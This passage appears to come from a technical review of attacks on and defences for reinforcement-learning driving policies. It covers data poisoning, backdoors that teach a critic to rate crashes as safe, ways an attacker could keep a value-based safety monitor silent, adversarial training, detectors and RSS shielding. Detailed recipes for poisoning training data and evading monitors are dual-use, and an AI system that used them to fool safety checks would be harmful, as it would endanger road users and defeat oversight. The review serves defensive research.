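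Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the rewards may matter in some cases. On one of the harder maps, their cloned policy failed in 31% of drives with the trigger and 35% without it, so the trigger had no visible effect. Two methods that use rewards failed in 78% and 100% of triggered drives on the same map. But the methods also differ in other ways, and the cloned policies were generally worse drivers. A direct test would change the actions in the same records but leave the rewards correct.

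There is better evidence that the choice of records matters. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, trained their own Q-network on clean data and selected the records with the largest temporal-difference errors:

error = | r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) |

They expected changes to these records to affect the value function most. In each selected record, they added a trigger, replaced the action with one that had a low value under their Q-network, and assigned it a high reward. They poisoned 5% of the data for three simulated robots and did not test the attack on driving.

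For a walking robot, a trigger at every tenth step reduced the return to 452 when records were selected by error and to 2,972 when they were selected at random. Without a trigger, the returns were 3,430 and 3,485, respectively. The advantage of selecting by error was much smaller when the trigger appeared at every twentieth step, with returns of 3,166 and 3,290.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the selected records amplify the attack as it spreads through the value function. But the errors are calculated before the attacker replaces the action and reward, so the altered records may have quite different errors. Another possible explanation is that large errors often occur when the robot is unstable and a bad action is especially harmful. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) targets such decisions directly, using advantages to choose which states to poison. It reports better results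 than earlier backdoor attacks on a physical wheeled robot, although the attacker controlled only part of what the robot observed.

### When the policy and the monitor share an input

A monitor that reads the value estimate is useful only if it works when the policy fails. The chance that neither responds to a danger is

P(policy fails) × P(monitor stays silent, given that the policy fails)

Suppose the policy misses 1% of dangers and the monitor misses 5%. If these failures are independent, both miss the same danger only 0.05% of the time. But if every error that makes the policy miss a danger also makes the monitor miss it, both miss the same 1%, and the monitor adds no protection.

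As in the earlier braking example, a false observation can produce this result even if the critic is accurate. Suppose the critic in the lorry example has learned the correct values, and a monitor raises an alarm when the critic's output falls below −2. If a false distance reading places the car in the far state when it is in the near one, the critic outputs −1.3 instead of −4 and the monitor raises no alarm. The opposite error may make the monitor stop the car needlessly.

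The policy and value networks can respond differently to the same input, so a change that misleads one may not mislead the other. An attacker who has the parameters of both could look for a change that misleads the policy while keeping the value estimate above the alarm threshold. The second condition rules out some of the changes that would mislead the policy, and might rule out all of them.

A backdoor attack can alter the training data so that the critic learns to rate a dangerous action as safe. Zhao and colleagues' altered records keep the original next state, even though the action now recorded did not lead to it. Suppose the original record shows the car stopping safely in front of the lorry. The attacker adds a trigger, changes the action to carrying on and sets the reward to 1. The drive still ends safely in this record, so the critic's target for carrying on is 1, although the real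 result would be −20. A monitor that relies on this critic could fail to warn when the trigger makes the car drive into the lorry.

An attacker could instead pair the trigger with a false collision penalty. The critic would then learn to output a low value whenever the trigger appears, and a monitor might brake on an empty road even if the policy would have driven normally.

The driving experiments do not test these predictions about monitors. Chen and colleagues and Gong and colleagues show that triggers can make policies drive badly, but we cannot tell from their failure rates and returns whether a value-based alarm would have sounded. Some offline methods deliberately lower the estimated values of actions that are rare in the data, which could limit the effect of forged rewards. The value estimate might also fall once the trigger disappears, although perhaps too late to prevent a crash.

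Zolfagharian and colleagues' highway monitor reads only Q-values, so it would have no other information to help it detect that they were false. Training a separate critic on clean data would protect a monitor from poisoned records, but the monitor would still misjudge the distance to the lorry if it read the same false observation as the policy.

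## Defences and independent safety checks

A defence can change how the car learns to drive, what its critic estimates, or which other software can overrule the policy. It may also slow the car or cause needless stops in normal traffic. An attacker who knows how the defence works can look for a way round it, so a defence that worked against older attacks may not stop new ones.

### Practising against a few well-timed attacks

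In adversarial training, the driving policy practises against an attacker, as in the retraining with VCAT and *ScenePilot*. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to altered observations with a method called CARRL. The task is again a left turn across traffic in SUMO. As in *Less is More*, the attacker is rewarded only for collisions, and it chooses when to attack and which acceleration to try to make the driving policy choose. It can alter at most five observations per drive. Training updates the attacker's choice of acceleration using only the steps where it attacks, because that choice has no effect on other steps.

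The driver and the attacker take turns to train. Five attacks in a full 30-step drive would make up only a sixth of the driver's experience, so CARRL stores attacked and normal steps in two separate replay buffers, the memories from which the training program draws past experience. Half of every training batch comes from each. CARRL also limits how much an attack may change the policy's choices:

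average of D(π(·|o), π(·|o + δ)) ≤ 0.1

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities with and without the attack. It is averaged over attacked steps only, because it is zero on all other steps and including them would hide large differences on the attacked ones.

The table shows collision rates at three limits on how much an attacker can change each input number. SAC-Lag penalises collisions during training. DARRL, a 2024 method by He, Huang and Lv, trains against an attacker that can alter every observation.

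| Limit | PPO | SAC-Lag | DARRL | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 3.7% | 18.3% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 82.2% | 31.8% | 51.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 50.5% | 57.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.07 | 90.0% | 61.3% | 65.2% | 38.7% |

The paper's headline result is a reduction in collisions of "at least 22.66%". This is the percentage-point difference at the largest limit between the best competing method (61.33%) and CARRL (38.67%). The relative reduction is 37% at that limit and about 90% at the two smaller limits.

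CARRL also slows the car. Without attacks, the CARRL policy averaged 10.98 m/s and the PPO policy 12.97 m/s, although neither crashed. Part of CARRL's advantage may come simply from driving 15% slower, which leaves more time to recover from an error. Comparing it with an ordinary policy trained to drive at the same speed would show how much.

Wei and colleagues also removed the limit on the number of attacks and compared CARRL with a version trained against this constant attack. CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower, so more of its drives must have ended with the car neither crashing nor completing the turn. If the figures are percentage points, the share of such drives was 33 points higher.

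The attacker in these tests knows the defended policy's parameters and uses them to calculate its changes. However, its design differs from that of the training attacker only in the number of attacks. Someone who knew how CARRL works might instead try to make the car stop in the junction, but neither version of the attacker receives a reward for that.

### Practising against a planned series of attacks

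*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes IGCARL, an earlier method from the same group, whose attacker can alter every observation. The attacker learns from the discounted sum of future collisions, so it can make a change that does no immediate harm but helps cause a crash several steps later. Many older training methods use attackers that pick the most damaging change at each step separately.

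The game is general-sum, meaning that the two sides' rewards do not have to cancel out. The rewards are the same as in *Less is More*, so the attacker gains nothing by slowing the car. The driver maximises its reward under two limits:

- E[Q_adv(o, a)] ≤ 0.01
- E[(π(o) − π(o + δ))²] ≤ 0.01

The first limit uses the attacker's critic, Q_adv, as a hazard signal because it estimates the risk of a crash if the attack continues. The training program gives Q_adv the correct observation and the acceleration the driver would choose, so the driver learns to avoid situations that an attacker could exploit. The second limit keeps the car's acceleration similar with and without the attack, as in CARRL.

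The limit of 0.01 does not correspond to a 1% chance of a crash, because the attacker's learning algorithm adds a bonus for varied behaviour to its Q-values. IGCARL also takes the lower of two critics' estimates. This is a sensible precaution against overestimating the attacker's chances, but it can understate the danger to the driver.

These are the shares of drives in which the car completed the turn without a collision:

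| Limit | SAC | SAC-Lag | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 98.5% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.03 | 35.4% | 16.8% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.05 | 6.5% | 4.8% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

The paper's claimed improvement of at least 27.9% is relative. At the largest limit, the success rate rose from 68.17% to 87.17%, or by 19 percentage points. At a limit of 0.03, the relative gain was 30.1%, or about 17 points. The claim excludes the smallest limit, where IGCARL did slightly worse than the other three methods in the table.

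IGCARL also did better at a limit of 0.05 than at 0.03, which is odd. An attacker allowed to make larger changes can still make small ones, so a perfect attack on the same policy would be at least as strong at the higher limit. Either the attacker fell well short of the worst case, or the tested policies differed between the two limits.

Without attacks, IGCARL was slightly slower than the fastest policy, averaging 12.57 m/s, or about 4% less. The paper gives the difference as 2.5%, but that figure matches IGCARL's speed under the strongest attack.

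Fan, Wei and colleagues also tested random noise and single-step changes along the policy's gradient, but measured only how much the acceleration changed. Of the other methods, TD3 appeared the most stable in the gradient test, yet it completed only 5% of turns against the learned attacker. A policy that reacts little to one small change can still crash after a series of them.

The IGCARL and CARRL results are hard to compare. With no attack, DARRL crashed in 1.5% of drives in the IGCARL experiments and 18.3% in the CARRL experiments, although both used a left turn in SUMO with the same default traffic density. The strength of a competing method evidently depends heavily on how the researchers trained it.

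### Practising against hostile traffic

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) takes the opposite view of the attacker's goal. Its method, ADV-0, gives the attacker the negative of the driver's whole reward, on the grounds that an attacker interested only in collisions will miss other failures, such as leaving the road. The attacker controls another vehicle and leaves the car's observations alone. Training repeats these steps:

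1. A traffic model proposes several paths for the other vehicle.
2. A quick geometric formula estimates the reward J that the car would earn against each path, based on its recent drives through the same scene.
3. The program picks a path with probability proportional to e^(−J/τ), so paths that hurt the driver more are more likely. The temperature τ controls how strong this preference is.
4. The traffic model learns from pairs of paths to favour the more harmful one, with a penalty for moving away from realistic traffic.
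5. The driver trains in the resulting traffic.

The formula in step 2 replaces a critic. It ranked 80% of pairs of paths in the same order as full simulations did. The paths it selected left the driver with an average reward of 29.9, close to the 27.6 from a perfect choice.

The researchers tested each driver against attackers it had not trained with, to see whether the gains carry over. CAT and SAGE are other methods of generating hostile traffic, and the last column uses a simpler heuristic. The figures are crash rates averaged over six learning algorithms. The ADV-0 attacker in this table had not been through step 4.

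| Driver trained in | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 | CAT | SAGE | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |

Compared with training in recorded traffic, training with ADV-0 lowered the crash rate by 8.5 percentage points against its own attacker and by 7.6 to 9.7 points against the other three, so the improvement was about as large against those attackers. The driver also crashed less in ordinary recorded traffic and completed slightly more of its route. But even the best of these drivers crashed in about one in six ordinary drives, and a stronger driver might gain less.

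The researchers also let the attacker adapt through step 4, which is the closest they came to testing an attacker who knows the defence. The adapted attacker reduced the ADV-0 driver's reward by a further 2.5%, compared with 4.9% for a driver trained without step 4.

In high-risk scenes from real driving logs, with traffic that reacted to the car, the ADV-0 driver had near misses in 63% of cases, compared with 90% for the driver trained in recorded traffic. A near miss is a close encounter without a collision, so a driver could also lower this rate by crashing more often. The ADV-0 driver also had a longer average shortest time-to-collision, at 0.99 seconds compared with 0.59.

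The paper supports these results with a theorem. The driver's expected reward in real traffic is at least its reward against the attacker minus

γ√2/(1 − γ) × V_max × √KL

where V_max is the largest possible value and KL measures how far the attacker's traffic departs from the original traffic model. At γ = 0.99 the first factor is 140. Even a small departure, with a KL of 0.01, would subtract 14 times the largest possible value, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice.

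### A critic that expects attacks

An ordinary critic assumes that the car will observe the road correctly from now on. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, train a second critic that assumes the opposite. Their method, WocaR-RL, first works out the set A(s′) of all actions that the policy might take in the next state if an attacker altered its observation within the limit ε. The training target then uses the worst of them:

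target = r + γ × min over a′ in A(s′) of Q_w(s′,a′)

In the earlier braking example, an attacker who can change the gap reading by 2 metres can make the car brake at anything from 1.4 to 2.6 m/s². An ordinary critic would use −1, the Q-value without an attack, and the worst-case critic would use −2.56, the lowest Q-value across that braking range. The policy then learns to choose actions with a high value under both critics. This would favour leaving a gap large enough for a braking error to be harmless.

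Liang and colleagues prove that repeated exact updates converge to the policy's true value under the worst possible attack. In practice, they approximate A(s′), the set of actions an attacker could make the policy choose in the next state s′, by passing upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer. This set can include actions that no permitted change would produce, so the value estimate tends to be too pessimistic.

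WocaR-RL also trains the policy to respond similarly to correct and altered observations, giving more weight to states where the highest and lowest Q-values are far apart. Attackers use the same kind of gap to decide when to attack.

The tests of WocaR-RL used Atari games and simulated robots, not driving. In *BankHeist*, the strongest attack reduced an ordinary DQN's score from 1,308 to 102. Under the same attack, WocaR-RL scored 754 and the best competing defence scored 508. Without an attack, WocaR-RL scored 1,220, about 7% less than the ordinary DQN. It took 18 hours to train, about the same as one competing defence and half as long as the other. These results are stronger evidence of robustness than a test against a fixed attack, because the attacker was a policy trained to exploit the one it was attacking.

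Worst-case value estimates can become too pessimistic. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) rebuilt the method on SAC and found that these estimates kept falling as the permitted attack grew. The researchers had to increase the attack and the weight of the worst case gradually during training. A driving policy that learned from such estimates too early might learn that never entering a junction is safest.

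The worst-case critic would not give a monitor reliable values either. During training, it receives correct states from the simulator and accounts for attacks only on later states. On the road, its current input may already be false. A monitor could allow for this by taking the critic's lowest value over every state within ε of the observation, but that would make the estimate even more pessimistic.

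### Several critics that can disagree

Engineers can also train several critics from different random starting points. Training brings their estimates close together in situations that are common in the training data, but does not ensure that they match elsewhere. If five critics output 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, the situation is probably common in the training data. If they output 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the average is still 5 but the estimate is unreliable, and the car can switch to a cautious fallback such as braking.

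*Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) used a simulated highway to test a policy that falls back on safe actions when a group of critics disagrees strongly. In situations unlike those in training, the critics' disagreement triggered this fallback, while a single DQN caused collisions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020), the fallback prevented every collision under training conditions and almost every collision when the other vehicles drove faster than in training.

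More training data can reduce disagreement between critics, but not the spread of returns that a distributional critic predicts, because that spread comes from the unpredictability of other drivers. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* measures the two separately. It trains each critic on a different random subset of the data to keep the critics from becoming too alike.

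*Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses a conventional driving policy as a fallback and claims that the combined system always performs better than this policy alone. That guarantee is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate used to decide when to switch to the fallback.

These methods address gaps in the training data, but an attacker does not need to create an unfamiliar situation. If a false reading reports a 20-metre gap as 22 metres, all the critics receive an ordinary scene and are likely to agree on its value. An attacker who knew about the critics could also search for a harmful change that keeps their disagreement low. The two 2020 experiments varied the traffic but included no such attacker.

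Frequent fallbacks also make the car drive worse. *Centaur* (2025) tested this for planners that turn sensor data directly into a path, using measures of uncertainty other than critics. The best measure detected 62.8% of failures. Every fallback lowered the overall driving score, and measures that detected more failures lowered it further because they triggered the cautious manoeuvre more often.

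### Detecting altered observations

A detector looks for signs that someone has tampered with the input. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, built one for a PPO policy on a simulated highway. It compares the outputs of the policy network's two hidden layers, 512 numbers in all, with those from 500 moments of normal driving. If they differ too much, the car stops in the emergency lane as a "failsafe" action. The detector needs no examples of attacks to train.

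The attacks forced the car to brake, accelerate or keep changing lanes. Eight of the 11 standard detection methods tested separated attacked moments from normal ones with an AUC that rounded to 1.00. That result is for the largest attack, which had a total size of 3 (the square root of the summed squares of all the input changes). Changing each of CARRL's 26 inputs by 0.05 gives a total of about 0.25 by the same measure, although the two simulators may scale their inputs differently.

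Pintor and colleagues then measured crashes with a threshold that raised a false alarm in 10% of normal steps. Their drives last up to 40 steps, so if false alarms at different steps were independent, 98.5% of full-length normal drives would contain at least one (1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.985). False alarms probably cluster, which would lower this figure, but the car would still stop very often for no reason. Assuming independence, keeping false alarms to one drive in 100 would require a rate of about 0.025% per step.

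The frequent alarms also inflate the safety results, because the researchers ended the simulation at the first alarm and assumed the car had stopped safely. Even an alarm that went off at random in 10% of steps would end most drives early and so prevent many of the recorded crashes.

The detector was not tested against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker would search for a change that produces the harmful action while keeping the hidden-layer activations within their normal range. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that attackers could get past ten detectors for image classifiers.

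*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) reports a test against an informed attacker, which had access to both parts of the defence: one detects suspicious observations and the other tries to restore the original ones. In some cases the defended agent earned more reward against this attacker than against the uninformed one. The researchers explain that it is hard to fool the policy and the detector together. But an informed attacker can always use the uninformed attacker's method, so its worse results show that the search for attacks was too weak. They do not show that the defence withstands every informed attack.

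Detectors of this type might also flag hostile traffic. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), by Gleave and colleagues, found that hostile opponents in robot games produced markedly different activity in the victim's network from normal opponents. A harmless but unusual scene, such as a horse on the road, could have the same effect.

### Rules that do not use the value estimate

A rule-based check calculates danger from distances and speeds. It ignores the reward and the critic, so a poisoned value estimate cannot mislead it.

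The simplest rule uses time-to-collision, which is 4 seconds for a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s. If both cars drive at the same speed, the gap never closes, so the rule raises no alarm even when they are 2 metres apart.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) covers this case by asking what would happen if the vehicle in front suddenly braked. The safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

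or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and ρ is the rear vehicle's response time, during which it may still accelerate at up to a. After that it brakes at b_min or harder, while the front vehicle brakes at b_max at most. With both vehicles at 15 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 26 metres.

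RSS also helps decide who is at fault in a crash. *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes it as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care, and proposes rewarding a simulated attacker only for crashes for which the car under test is responsible. This would discourage the attacker from ramming the car.

This kind of check becomes a defence, which researchers call shielding, when it can block the policy's actions. If its readings are correct, it can stop a backdoored policy from accelerating into a lorry and catch an attack that alters only the policy's copy of the observations. It helps less against hostile drivers because, although it can make the car restore its distance after another vehicle cuts in, it cannot prevent a crash that no manoeuvre would avoid.

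The check fails when it uses the same false readings as the policy. The CARRL driver observes vehicles up to 200 metres away. If its software divided distances by 200, a change of 0.05 in the scaled value would amount to 10 metres. In the RSS example, a true gap of 20 metres is too short, but a reported gap of 30 metres passes. The same error raises the calculated time-to-collision from 4 to 6 seconds when the gap is closing at 5 m/s. Fan, Wei and colleagues similarly criticise methods that check or constrain a driving policy's actions for typically assuming correct observations.

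An attacker who knows the rule knows how large the false gap has to be. The check can allow for this if the error has a known limit. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops shields that remain safe when observations arrive late, and tests them in CARLA. Such a shield must account for every state the car could have reached since the last observation. If the same idea were applied to altered distances, a check that allowed for errors of up to 10 metres would require a reported gap of 36 metres instead of 26.

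At 15 m/s, this raises the time between the two vehicles from 1.7 to 2.4 seconds. In dense traffic, other drivers would often move into such a gap, and the car would have to slow down again each time. A separate sensor for the check, such as a radar that the policy does not use, would avoid this problem unless the attacker can deceive both sensors in the same way.
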